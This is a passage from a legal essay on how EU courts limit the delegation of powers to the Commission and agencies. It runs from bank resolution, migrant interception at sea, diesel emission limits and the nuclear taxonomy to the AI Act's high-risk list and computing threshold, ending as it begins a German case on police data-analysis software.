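Simoncini would therefore drop the distinction between technical and political powers, and she wants legislation to specify how an agency and an institution share responsibility. The Court has not gone that far. Its remark about inextricable links supports her description of technical work, but the Court concluded from those links that the Commission must approve and answer for the whole scheme.

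Simoncini also finds two competing models in the case law. ESMA may act alone within statutory criteria, but the Board needs the Commission's endorsement even though statutory criteria limit its discretion too. The Court has not explained when each model applies. She suggests that it should depend on how much discretion is involved, which again raises the problem of measuring discretion.

### ABLV and the decision not to act

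The Court had a chance to say more in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate the bank as a money laundering concern, and ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars. On 23 February the ECB found that ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing or likely to fail. The Board agreed but decided the same day that resolving them was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV challenged this decision, arguing among other things that the Board had no power to decide formally against a resolution.

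The case reached the Court of Justice after ABLV lost before the General Court. Advocate General Biondi (2025), in *ABLV Bank v CRU*, wrote that the appeal was mainly about the limits of the Board's powers. Budinska, in *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine*, asks more specifically whether the Board could take such a decision without the Commission's approval.

The Grand Chamber held on 11 December 2025 that the Single Resolution Board can reject a resolution without endorsement. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains that the regulation requires endorsement only for a resolution scheme. To reject a resolution, the Board need only find that the conditions are not all met. Its discretion is narrower than when it adopts a scheme, because it does not choose tools or balance the interests they affect. Its decision ends the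 procedure without imposing measures or committing money. The Court added that its 2024 statements about the Board's lack of independent power applied only to resolution schemes. Dominique Laboureix, who chairs the Board, welcomed the confirmation that it can make these decisions "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

*ABLV* thus answers part of Simoncini's question. An agency may decide alone where its discretion is narrower and its decision has limited direct effects, but it needs an institution's approval for a wider choice with more serious effects. The distinction makes sense for choosing tools and spending money, but it is less convincing for the public interest, which the Board has to assess in both cases. The Council can overrule a finding that there is a public interest, but no institution has to check a finding that there is none, even though the bank then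 goes into national insolvency, as it would after an objection by the Council. The Court would reply that the bank's own failure causes the insolvency. That may be legally correct, but a finding of no public interest can matter as much to an uninsured depositor as a finding that there is one.

### Evidence of a real decision

The Commission's signature and legal responsibility do not prove that it made up its own mind. The same problem arises when an official signs what a program has proposed. The Banco Popular litigation suggests four kinds of evidence a court could look for: time, information, reasons and the power to refuse.

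Whether the approver still had time to act usefully on an objection matters more than the time between the final document and the signature. The General Court was right that the latter shows little by itself. At 5.13 a.m., it was doubtful that the Commission still had enough time. If the Board had used its full eight hours for amendments, the new scheme would have been ready after one in the afternoon, and Banco Popular would have had to open its branches without enough cash. The Commission's real opportunity to change the plan came earlier, during the drafting.

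The Commission had plenty of information, but most of the information in the court file came from the Board or people working with it. An approver in that position can spot an inconsistency in a plan more easily than a mistaken assumption that everyone involved shares. A brief second opinion on the valuation would have been a better check than another draft, as would having someone who had not worked on the scheme compare the sale with a bail-in.

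Reasons in the approver's own words would show which alternatives it had considered. They are not conclusive, because the staff who helped prepare a scheme can also write a persuasive case for it. But they commit the approver to an argument, which gives a judge much more to test than a sentence of agreement does.

The power to refuse depends on what happens after a refusal. The Commission had a strong legal power to refuse the scheme, but at dawn the alternative was a disorderly bank failure. It told the General Court that it had been involved in preparations for all possible outcomes since 2 May. If those preparations included a fallback plan ready for use that night, the Commission could have refused the sale.

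The most convincing evidence that the Commission did more than rubber-stamp the scheme would be a change that it had demanded and the Board had at first resisted. The General Court rejected the rubber-stamp argument but cited no such change. That does not prove that the Commission approved the scheme blindly, since two teams that have worked on a problem together for two weeks may agree.

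## Intercepting migrants at sea: what counts as an essential element of an EU law

The Meroni doctrine keeps policy choices with the EU institutions, but it doesn't determine which institution must make them. Article 290 TFEU reserves some of these choices, the "essential elements" of a law, for the legislature. The Court of Justice began to define essential elements decades before that article existed, in disputes about farm subsidies. It gave its most detailed definition in 2012, when it decided who may tell border guards what to do with a boat carrying migrants.

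### Export deposits and missing sheep

The *Köster* case of 1970 concerned Commission rules that required exporters of farm products to pay a deposit to get a licence. They lost the deposit if they did not export in time. The treaty gave the power to organise agricultural markets to the Council, but the Court upheld the Commission's rules. As Volpato explains in *Towards a Legal Framework for the Delegation of Powers in the EU*, it was enough that the Council had itself adopted "the basic elements of the matter to be dealt with".

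The Court of Justice of the EU said more about what is basic in *Federal Republic of Germany v Commission of the European Communities* (1992). The Council had created a premium for sheep farmers and a temporary income aid, and the Commission had added penalties for false claims. A sheep farmer who deliberately claimed for animals he did not have also lost the next year's premium. Someone who wrongly received 1,000 pounds of income aid through a serious irregularity would have to return it with interest, pay the usual 30 per cent surcharge of 300 pounds, and go without such aid for 12 months.

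Germany argued that only the Council could create such penalties, because they affected fundamental rights and were therefore essential. Volpato recognises German legal tradition in this argument. The Court rejected it, holding that only provisions that "give concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of Community policy" are essential. The penalties only protected money that the Council had set aside for a policy it had already chosen. The Council also did not have to specify the type of penalty or a maximum, because a general authorisation was enough. Article 290 TFEU is now stricter on this point, because it requires the legislature to define the content and scope of a delegation.

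The early test had some effect. Volpato mentions a later case in which the Court treated the definition of "operator" in an agricultural market regulation as essential. But the legislature could usually state broad objectives and leave the rest to the Commission. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky (2013) write in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* that the doctrine mainly prevented the executive from amending a law indirectly.

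### What the guards could do

The Schengen Borders Code of 2006 set common rules for controlling the EU's external borders. Its Article 12 described border surveillance in general terms. Guards were to prevent unauthorised crossings, patrol sensitive places, change their hours often and apprehend people who crossed illegally. Article 12(5) allowed "additional measures" to supplement non-essential elements of the Code.

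The Commission wanted to use this power for joint operations at sea, which the EU border agency Frontex coordinates. It asked a working group of member states, Frontex and two international organisations for refugees and migration to produce guidelines. The group could not agree on what refugee law required, what role Frontex should have or where to land intercepted people. The Commission then drafted its own rules. When a committee of national representatives gave no opinion on them, the draft went to the Council, which adopted an amended version on 26 April 2010 as Decision 2010/252.

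The Court of Justice of the EU's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012) sets out its content. The binding part covered ships that guards had reasonable grounds to suspect of carrying people who wanted to avoid border checks. The guards could:

- stop, board and search the ship, and question the people on board
- seize the ship and apprehend the people
- order the ship to change course away from territorial waters
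- take the ship or the people to a country outside the EU, or hand them over to its authorities
- take them to a member state participating in the operation.

The Council labelled the rest of the decision "non-binding guidelines". Participating units had to help any vessel or person in distress. Unless the operation's plan specified otherwise, they were to give priority to landing people in the country their ship had left, or one whose waters it had passed through.

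For some migrants, where they were put ashore could matter more than any other part of the decision. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky recall that Italy returned a group of Eritreans and Somalis to Libya without examining their personal circumstances. In February 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the prohibitions on inhuman treatment and collective expulsion.

### Parliament's objection and the Council's defence

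The European Parliament voted 336 to 253, with 30 abstentions, to veto the draft, but the veto failed because it required a majority of all members, including those who were absent. Vetoing a delegated act requires the same majority, and as EU Law Live points out, Parliament cannot amend such an act or object to only part of it. In a legislative procedure, it can propose amendments and normally decide by a majority of those present.

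Parliament's president then took the Council to court, at the unanimous request of the civil liberties committee. The Council replied that Parliament should have used its veto and could not sue instead. The Court disagreed, because a chance to scrutinise a measure in advance does not replace judicial review.

Parliament accepted the decision's objectives and asked the Court to keep the rules in force until new ones were ready, but it objected to the procedure. The Code did not specify what border guards could do to ships or people, so Parliament argued that the Council had given the guards far-reaching new powers. Parliament also argued that the decision did not secure the right to claim asylum for people intercepted on the high seas, and that rescue and landing were not "surveillance".

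The Council considered all this mere implementation. The Council of the EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), a note from its Legal Service to the member states' ambassadors, summarises the argument. The Council argued that Article 12 already contained the objective of apprehending people who crossed illegally, and that national guards could apply it without further EU rules. In its view, the decision created no new powers because it repeated what international maritime law already allowed, so that guards from different countries would apply that law in the same way. The Council also argued that the legislature may itself determine what is essential, and that the legislature had regulated checks at border crossings in detail but deliberately kept surveillance general.

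The defence is fairly convincing for the power to stop a boat, since guards can hardly apprehend people at sea without it. It is much weaker for the rules on where to take them afterwards, because an instruction to apprehend people does not imply that they should go to Libya rather than Italy.

### Two reasons for annulment

On 5 September 2012 the Court annulled the decision. It held that deciding what is essential "must be based on objective factors amenable to judicial review", and that the legislature's own assessment does not settle the question. Judges must also consider the features of the policy area. The legislature had described the additional measures in Article 12(5) as non-essential. If that description had been decisive, the limit on delegation would have applied only when the legislature wanted it to. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky note that the Court had long used the same formula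 in disputes about the legal basis of EU laws but had never applied it to essential elements.

*Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) discusses a 2017 case, brought by the vacuum cleaner manufacturer Dyson, that showed the formula's practical effect. A directive required energy labels to reflect consumption during use. The Commission's rules led to tests with empty dust containers, because it thought that only those gave reproducible results. The General Court deferred to the Commission's wide discretion. The Court of Justice considered this a mistake, because the Commission's discretion within its mandate does not extend to setting the mandate's limits. It reviewed the question itself and found that consumption during use was an essential element of the directive.

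In the sea borders case, the Court annulled the rules on two grounds. One was that they required "political choices falling within the responsibilities of the European Union legislature", because they involved weighing conflicting interests. Article 12 described the guards' duties only in the abstract. For example, the use of force could be compulsory, subject to authorisation or forbidden, depending on the choices made. Boarding a ship could also interfere with the sovereign rights of the country whose flag it flew.

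The Court's other ground was that powers to stop people, seize their vessel and take them to a particular place might interfere with their fundamental rights "to such an extent that the involvement of the European Union legislature is required". It was enough that the decision gave guards these powers, so the Court did not have to find that they had violated anyone's rights. Like the German severity test, this ground depends on how serious an interference is. Severity is the main test of essentiality in Germany, but a provision of EU law can be essential even if it does not seriously interfere with rights.

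The judgment separated the grounds less clearly. After explaining both, the Court concluded that the provisions required "political choices", as if a serious interference with rights were one kind of political choice. In *Czech Republic v Commission* (2017), which Volpato quotes, the Court joined the two grounds with "or", so either is sufficient.

The emphasis on severity also helps reconcile the judgment with the sheep case. A farmer excluded from a premium for a year loses money, whereas a migrant taken to another country loses his liberty for a time and perhaps his only chance to ask for asylum. Volpato points out that the Court has never treated every interference with fundamental rights as essential.

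Advocate General Mengozzi had reached the same result for slightly different reasons. He counted sensitive or controversial issues as essential, along with effects on fundamental rights and on relations with other countries. The Court did not adopt controversy as a separate criterion, and the German Constitutional Court had also declined to do so in the spelling case.

The guidelines were binding in effect, despite the label "non-binding", because they formed part of the plan for every Frontex operation and participants had to comply with that plan. The Court annulled the whole decision because its practical arrangements were closely connected with the essential rules. As Parliament had asked, the Court kept the decision's effects in force until new rules replaced it.

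In April 2013 the Commission proposed a regulation for Parliament and the Council to adopt together. Its draft required guards to take account of human rights in the country of landing and to assess people's personal circumstances before putting them ashore. By then, the European Court of Human Rights' judgment against Italy had given the Commission guidance on both, so the change of procedure does not fully explain these requirements. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky still found the draft inadequate, partly because it gave migrants no right to an appeal that would suspend their removal.

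### Europol's list of countries

After this victory, Parliament tried to use the fundamental rights ground against a much less drastic measure. Europol, the European police office, may conclude cooperation agreements with non-EU countries on a list. In May 2014 the Council added Brazil, Georgia, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates by an implementing decision, for which it had to consult Parliament but did not need its approval. According to the European Parliament's *List of third States and organisations with which Europol shall conclude agreements*, members rejected the draft by 679 votes to 11 because the Commission had just proposed a new Europol regulation that would change the procedure.

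Parliament sued again, arguing that adding a country to Europol's list had serious consequences for fundamental rights and that legislation should therefore set the conditions for doing so (Fahey, 2016, *Treading on Whose Toes?*). Europol's agreements can lead to the transfer of personal data, and a person may be harmed if their police file reaches a foreign government.

The Court dismissed the action on 10 September 2015. It regarded relations with other countries as ancillary to Europol's main activities and found that the listing did not involve a political choice for the legislature. Listing a country did not by itself allow Europol to send it personal data. The Court confirmed that some interferences with fundamental rights are so serious that the legislature must act, but found that the listing was not one of them. Chamon reads the judgment as rejecting the idea that any effect on human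 rights makes a measure essential.

The result makes sense if the list is considered alone. When the Council adds a country, people whose data Europol might later transfer are not immediately worse off, whereas border guards could use the powers in Decision 2010/252 on the next boat they intercepted. Still, choosing which governments Europol may work with seems at least partly political, and the list exists only to make agreements possible. If judges assess each step separately, the early steps may never seem serious enough to count as essential, even though they determine what can happen later. Fahey also asks how far the Council can extend the EU's external activities without Parliament.

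### Is "political choice" a usable test?

Most executive rules involve some choice between interests. Even the method for testing a vacuum cleaner can favour one manufacturer over another. Lawyers therefore wanted to know which choices are political enough to require the legislature. Chamon (2013) thought the Court had missed an opportunity to explain this and called the notion of political choices "far from clarifying". Volpato reports that Chamon and Ritleng similarly objected that the phrase adds little to the "fundamental guidelines" of 1992. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky welcomed the judgment but found the Court's definition more abstract than Mengozzi's.

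The wording is also close to circular. A choice is reserved for the legislature if it is a political choice "falling within the responsibilities" of the legislature, but the test should help determine which choices those are. The fundamental rights ground has the same defect, since an interference requires the legislature's involvement when it is serious enough to require it.

In a dispute about emissions trading, this uncertainty led two EU courts to opposite conclusions about the same directive. The German company DK Recycling wanted additional free emission allowances on grounds of undue hardship. The General Court thought that the Commission could have provided for such cases without changing an essential element of the directive. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could not, because the legislature had chosen a harmonised allocation by sector and a hardship clause would have required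 case-by-case exceptions. Chamon was not persuaded that every hardship clause would have conflicted with that choice.

The best reply to the objection is that judges can start from the legal texts instead of the phrase "political choice". Chamon suggests that they examine the objectives and content of the enabling law, then the content of the executive measure, and finally how the two relate. This method gives a fairly clear answer for the sea borders decision. The Code required guards to apprehend people but did not specify what to do next. The Council could have ordered them to take everyone to the nearest EU port, to return everyone to the country of departure, or to hear each person first. Article 12 gave no guidance on choosing among these options, which would have had very different effects on the migrants, the coastal states and the countries of departure. A judge can establish all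 this without first deciding whose responsibility the choice was, which avoids the circularity.

The method also applies to modest measures. In the 2017 Czech case, the Commission had supplemented a directive on traffic information systems by requiring member states to appoint independent bodies to monitor compliance. The Court found no essential element, because these bodies only collected information and wrote reports. Companies only had to identify themselves, describe their service and declare that they followed the rules. Chamon adds that powers to search premises and impose fines might still have fit the mandate's wording, but the legislature would have had to create them itself.

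The threshold is still vague. The Court has long allowed the legislature to give the Commission wide discretion, and Volpato finds it far from clear when using that discretion becomes a political choice. Chamon's method helps a lawyer see that seizing a ship is more clearly essential than collecting a company's contact details, but not at what point between the two a measure becomes essential.

Three weeks after the judgment, the Council's Legal Service advised that whenever a delegated or implementing act might affect fundamental rights, Parliament and the Council should consciously decide whether the possible interference is serious enough to be essential. It added that the legislature should state its assessment in the law so that a court can review it. The lawyers expected that this could reduce how much the legislature delegates in future.

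## Diesel limits, nuclear power and high-risk AI: when a number or a list is essential

EU judges have applied the essential-elements rule to how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit on a test drive and to whether a nuclear power station counts as a green investment. These seem less obviously matters for the legislature than whether border guards may seize a boat and take its passengers to another country. In both cases, the judges looked for political choices or serious interferences with fundamental rights. Their rulings also matter for the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission change a list of high-risk uses and a number that determines which AI models face the strictest duties.

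### From 80 milligrams to 168

A 2007 EU regulation limits emissions from new cars. A diesel car could emit 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard but only 80 under Euro 6, which applied to new types of car from September 2014. Parliament and the Council wrote these limits into an annex and left the test procedures to the Commission. For years cars were tested only in a laboratory, and many that passed emitted far more on the road. In September 2015 the US authorities accused Volkswagen of breaking emission rules, and the company admitted that its software had detected the laboratory test and switched off the emission controls afterwards.

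The Commission then added a test on real roads, using a portable measuring device. In April 2016 it set the highest passing result by multiplying the Euro 6 limit by a "conformity factor", which was 2.1 at first and 1.5 later. A diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams could therefore pass with 168 (80 × 2.1) during a transitional period, close to what Euro 5 had allowed, and with 120 (80 × 1.5) after it.

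The Commission explained the factor as an allowance for uncertainty. It added 0.5 for the portable device's errors and a temporary 0.6 for differences between test drives. It told the judges that the same car might do much better on a summer afternoon in Estonia than on a winter morning in Luxembourg.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which restrict traffic to reduce air pollution, challenged the new figures. They argued that only the legislature could relax the limit. The Commission agreed that it had no power to change the 80-milligram limit, but denied having done so. It pointed out that the limit was still in the annex and still applied in the laboratory, and that a car now had to pass two tests instead of one.

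### When a multiplier changes the limit

The EU General Court ruled for the cities in December 2018. According to its press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), the court annulled the emission figures but left the rest of the road test intact. It also kept the figures in force for up to a year after the end of any appeal, to give the EU time to replace them.

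The Commission had used a procedure that predated Article 290 but was subject to the same ban on changing essential elements. In *Arrêt du Tribunal (neuvième chambre élargie)* (2018), the EU General Court described the nitrogen oxide limits as the regulation's central element, since all its other provisions serve to enforce these and similar limits. The court also pointed out that Parliament and the Council had set the limits themselves and had not expressly allowed the Commission to change them. For soot and other particles, by contrast, the regulation required the Commission to "recalibrate" the existing limits and to introduce new ones based on the number of particles.

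This contrast is awkward because particle limits serve the same purpose as nitrogen oxide limits. If a limit is essential because the rest of the regulation serves it, the Commission should not be able to change either. If the Commission may change particle limits because the legislature expressly permitted it, the legislature in effect decides what is essential, an idea the Court of Justice had rejected in the sea borders case. Recalibrating may only mean converting an old limit to fit a new measurement method, which would explain part of the permission but not the new limits on particle numbers. Nobody had challenged that power, so the judges did not have to resolve the problem.

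They then asked whether the Commission had really changed the nitrogen oxide limit. Cars had to meet it in normal use, and therefore also during a road test. By accepting 168 or 120 milligrams, the Commission had changed the limit in practice, even though the figure in the annex stayed the same.

The General Court distinguished between multiplying the limit and correcting the device's reading. Arithmetically, the two are the same: with a limit of 80 milligrams, a reading of 120 passes whether one multiplies the limit by 1.5 or divides the reading by 1.5. The judges' argument about the size of the margin is better. If the device can be wrong by as much as the Commission assumed, a reading of 120 may mean that the car emits 80 milligrams, 120 or even 160. The test therefore could not show whether a car met the limit or emitted twice as much. To reduce differences between test drives, the Commission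 could have prescribed a representative route and driving style instead of accepting an error of 60 per cent.

On this reasoning, a technical parameter changes an essential element once it is large enough, but the General Court did not say how large. The Commission was already planning to reduce the later factor from 1.5 to 1.43, which would have lowered the highest permitted reading from 120 milligrams to about 114. The judges would probably have objected to the lower limit as well, but they might have accepted an allowance of a few milligrams.

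### Why the appeal left the point open

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, Bobek (2021) advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeals. He regarded the conformity factor by itself as a non-essential technical detail, but agreed that a sufficiently lenient factor could indirectly amend the limit, because nobody could then check whether cars complied with the limit.

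The Commission's side replied, reasonably, that the new rules had only improved matters, since no car had previously needed to pass a road test. Bobek accepted that this was probably true of the cars on the market, but he compared the Commission's rules with the law, which had required 80 milligrams all along. If manufacturers have been breaking a rule, the Commission may not use their violations as the baseline and claim credit for tolerating smaller ones. Whether 2.1 and 1.5 were too lenient was a question of fact, which the Court of Justice does not normally reconsider on appeal.

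The Court of Justice decided the case on other grounds in January 2022. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ville de Paris and Others v. European Commission*, the Court held that the EU rules on approving cars concern their sale, not their later use. The cities could therefore still restrict traffic locally. Since the new figures did not directly affect the cities' powers, their actions were inadmissible. The General Court's finding about the essential element lost its legal force, though the Court of Justice had not said it was wrong.

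Bobek had considered it a close call whether the cities could sue. He had warned that the Commission often works out technical rules with the industry concerned, and would have an incentive to please that industry if only it could challenge the result. Member states can sue without showing that a measure affects them directly, but in this case Germany and Hungary were defending the Commission's figures.

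The idea of an indirect amendment appears again in a General Court judgment of 2 September 2026, which Eckes and Mähönen (2026) discuss in *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?* The court held that an implementing power does not allow the Commission to rewrite legislation, even indirectly. This time the rule worked against environmental groups, which had tried to challenge the legislature's climate targets through a complaint about the Commission's measures.

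### Nuclear power as a green investment

The diesel cases concerned a number the legislature had fixed, while a later dispute concerned something it had left out of the EU's Taxonomy Regulation of 2020. The regulation defines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable, so that investors can recognise them. An activity must contribute substantially to an environmental objective such as limiting climate change, do no significant harm to the other objectives and respect certain minimum safeguards. It must also meet technical screening criteria, which the Commission sets by delegated act.

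In March 2022 the Commission adopted criteria under which nuclear power and fossil gas can qualify as sustainable. A new nuclear plant, for example, may qualify if it receives its construction permit by 2045. France welcomed the plan and Germany opposed it (Bundestag, *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025*, 2025), but motions to block it failed in both the Council and Parliament. A member of the European Parliament sued, partly because he considered the matter essential, but the General Court rejected his action because he had no standing. Austria, which had standing as a member state, argued with Luxembourg's support that, among other things, the status of nuclear power was a controversial political question for the legislature.

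In the Kalkar case, the German Constitutional Court treated the decision whether to permit nuclear energy at all as essential. The taxonomy raises a related but different question, because it does not license any reactors.

In *Autriche c. Commission* (2025), the EU General Court ruled against Austria on 10 September. It identified the environmental objectives, the general conditions for sustainability and the requirements for the screening criteria as essential elements, all of which the legislature had settled. The legislature had expressly excluded electricity from solid fossil fuels such as coal but otherwise treated technologies neutrally, so the Commission could decide which activities met the conditions. The court added that if the legislature had to list every technology itself, its law would soon be out of date.

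The judges also considered the controversy irrelevant, because Article 290 reserves a field's essential elements for the legislature, not its political and controversial ones. The same judgment defines essential elements as those that require political choices. These statements are compatible if "political" means disputed between governments in the first and concerned with a law's basic aims in the second, since governments can quarrel bitterly over how to apply a law whose basic aims are settled. The German judges had taken a similar view of the controversy over the spelling reform.

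The General Court took the view that the legislature had made the political choice by not excluding nuclear power. This is harder to accept, since Parliament and the Council may have said nothing because they could not agree. In the sea borders case, the Court of Justice treated the lack of rules on what guards should do as a sign that someone still had to make the choice.

The taxonomy did give the Commission more guidance than the border guards had received. Nuclear power qualified as a transitional activity, a category limited to activities with no technologically and economically feasible low-carbon alternative. Such an activity must also match the best emission levels in its industry, and it must not hold back cleaner alternatives or tie up money in carbon-intensive plants for decades.

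These conditions still left the Commission something to weigh. It considered that there were not enough low-carbon alternatives to meet demand continuously and reliably. Austria objected that the taxonomy was supposed to classify investments by their environmental effects, not to secure the electricity supply. The EU General Court sided with the Commission because security of supply is an aim of EU energy policy and an alternative is only feasible if enough of it is available. That reading is defensible, but it allowed the Commission to weigh a reliable supply against environmental objections, and the Court of Justice had given the need to weigh conflicting interests as a reason for involving the legislature.

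The distinction also affects how closely judges review a measure. As in the Dyson case, they decide for themselves what is essential. But once they classify something as a technical criterion, they overturn the Commission's complex assessments only for manifest errors. To show such an error, Austria would have needed enough evidence to make the Commission's view of nuclear power implausible.

Austria's argument about fundamental rights was weaker. Austria claimed that including nuclear power interfered with financial companies' property rights and business freedom, but offered no evidence of serious interference.

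EREF (2025), a renewable energy lobby group whose members compete with gas and nuclear for investors, called the judgment "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear". That goes too far, because the Commission still has to respect the regulation's conditions. But the judgment does make it easier for a divided legislature to pass a dispute on to the Commission. Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling* (2025) reported on 20 November 2025 that Austria had appealed. An appeal can raise only points of law, so Austria can ask the Court of Justice to reconsider what is essential, but not to reassess the evidence on nuclear power.

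### The list of high-risk AI uses

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, works much like the taxonomy. The legislature defined categories, and the Commission can adjust what falls into them. Providers of high-risk AI systems must, among other things, manage risks, check their training data and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A program that assesses whether tenants qualify for a housing allowance would normally be on this list.

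The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces them to the final amending regulation, which appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The following table gives the main powers over classification in the Act's original 2024 wording. For the exact current text, readers can compare it with Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes.

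| What the Commission may do | Conditions in the 2024 wording |
|---|---|
| Add or modify a high-risk use (Article 7(1)) | The use belongs to one of the eight areas, and its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |
| Remove a use (Article 7(3)) | No significant risk remains, and the overall level of protection does not fall |
| Add or modify exemptions for listed uses (Article 6(6)) | There is concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk, and the overall level of protection does not fall |
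| Change the computing threshold for general-purpose models (Article 51(3)) | The change is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art |

The Commission has to consider eleven factors when it assesses the risk of a use. They include how independently the software acts, how much harm it could do, whether people can avoid it and whether someone can reverse the result. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act under the AI Act, and may extend this period by another three. They had similar opportunities to stop the diesel figures and the nuclear criteria, but let both pass.

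The Commission's power to add uses to Annex III would probably survive a challenge, because the legislature chose the eight areas and judges can check whether a new use belongs to one of them. The annex covers software that prices life and health insurance, and the Commission could add car insurance if it showed that the risk was as great. It could not add companion chatbots for lonely teenagers, however harmful, because they fit none of the eight areas.

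They would find it harder to check the comparison of risks. The listed uses range from detecting cheating in exams to evaluating evidence in criminal cases. If the Commission may use the least dangerous of these for comparison, many uses will qualify. The eleven factors have no weights, so two careful officials could rank the same systems differently.

Removing a use would affect people more directly. If the Commission removed software that assesses benefit claims from the high-risk list, a housing office could keep using its program while the provider no longer had to meet the high-risk requirements. A court might hold, as in the case about Europol's list of countries, that the removal itself does not interfere with anyone's rights. But the legislature may have tolerated the use only because of those requirements. The meaning of the "overall" level of protection is also unclear. The condition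 might allow the Commission to offset the tenants' loss with better protection for job applicants, or it might require every affected group to remain as well protected as before.

The diesel cases are most relevant to the exemptions. A provider can already avoid the high-risk rules if its listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Suppose the Commission also exempted every system whose output an official signs. Annex III would stay the same, just as the 80-milligram limit stayed in its annex, but many of the listed systems would escape the rules. On the General Court's reasoning, the Commission would in effect have changed the list. The condition about the overall level of protection should prevent such a broad exemption, but somebody would have to enforce it. A tenant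 who sued the Commission might fail for the same reason as the three cities, and would then depend on a national court referring the matter to Luxembourg.

### New powers since 2026

The 2026 amendments gave the Commission more to decide. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission may instead set AI-specific health and safety requirements for those products by delegated act.

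It may also identify products to which particular requirements of the AI Act do not fully apply. The amending regulation, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, permits this only where other EU product rules protect health, safety or fundamental rights to an equivalent level.

This second power has a fairly clear limit, at least for physical safety. An engineer can compare two sets of rules that both require an emergency stop on a machine. It is much less clear how to compare a general ban on dangerous products with the AI Act's detailed duties to examine training data for bias.

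The power over machinery raises a different problem because it covers the content of the requirements as well as their scope. In the taxonomy case, the Commission could set screening criteria because the legislature had already defined the objectives, the general conditions and the requirements for those criteria. The same reasoning would support the machinery power if the legislature has set the level of safety that the new requirements must achieve. If the Commission could choose that level freely, its decision would be much more like setting the diesel limit than choosing how to measure emissions.

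### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the 2024 wording, a model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach this number in about 29 days.

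The AI Act's computing threshold works more like the road test than the 80-milligram limit, even though Parliament and the Council wrote the threshold into the law and companies' duties depend on it. The 80 milligrams were the actual rule, so a carmaker could not have argued that its 100 milligrams were harmless. The road test showed whether a car complied with that rule. Similarly, the amount of computing is a sign of a model's capabilities, which are what matters under the Act. A provider may therefore argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk although it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it.

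The Act also expressly instructs the Commission to adjust the threshold. That instruction would not make the power lawful if the number were essential, but in the diesel cases the General Court relied partly on the lack of one. The fundamental rights ground is unlikely to change the result, because the duties fall mainly on companies. Moderate updates are therefore probably lawful.

The condition that the threshold must reflect the state of the art gives limited guidance, because it could justify either lowering or raising the threshold. Better methods might let a company train a model as capable as an earlier 10^25 model with only 2 × 10^24 operations, while the leading companies have moved on to 10^26. The Commission should then lower the threshold to 2 × 10^24 if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, but could raise it to 10^26, fifty times as high, if it is meant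 to catch only the most advanced models.

The Act supports both readings. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But it also gives improved algorithms as a reason to adjust the threshold, which favours lowering it, because better algorithms let companies reach the same capabilities with less computing. The choice determines whether smaller companies must pay to comply with the strictest duties, and whether the public stays protected from dangerous capabilities once they become cheap to develop.

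Austria could argue, with some justification, that this is a political choice. The Commission would answer, as it could in the taxonomy case, that the legislature set a criterion and deliberately left room for technical progress. That answer is convincing if the change follows from measured improvements in training methods, but not if the Commission raises the threshold so far that the presumption no longer covers any model, because that would abolish a rule the Commission may only update. The cases give no figure for when an update becomes too large.

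## Police data analysis and air passenger screening: who sets the criteria software applies

Two courts limited what software may do in police work before the EU adopted the AI Act. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided whether programs that screen air passengers may change the criteria they apply. In February 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on programs that search and link police data, and decided which rules about them parliament must put in the statute.

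### A search across police records

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program for searching and linking data, from the American company Palantir. The Hessian police ran it as hessenDATA. Their older systems did not work together, which had become obvious during a nationwide series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. In 2018 the Hessian parliament gave the program its own legal basis, section 25a of the state's police act. Hamburg adopted a nearly identical provision in 2019, but its police had not yet used it when the case was heard.

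In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court examined hessenDATA, a platform with automatic access to three police databases. One of them, the case management system, held notes on almost everything the police dealt with, including traffic accidents, so it contained the names of many witnesses and victims. The platform could also use data from seized phones and from radio cell queries, which show which phones connected to a particular mast. A single query produces about 100,000 pieces of data.

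Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, the aim was to avert a danger. The other 12,000 were precautions against serious crimes, for which the statute did not require any specific danger. The Court examined only this precautionary use because the complainants had not sufficiently substantiated their other objections, so the power to avert dangers stayed in force.

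### Which data, and which methods

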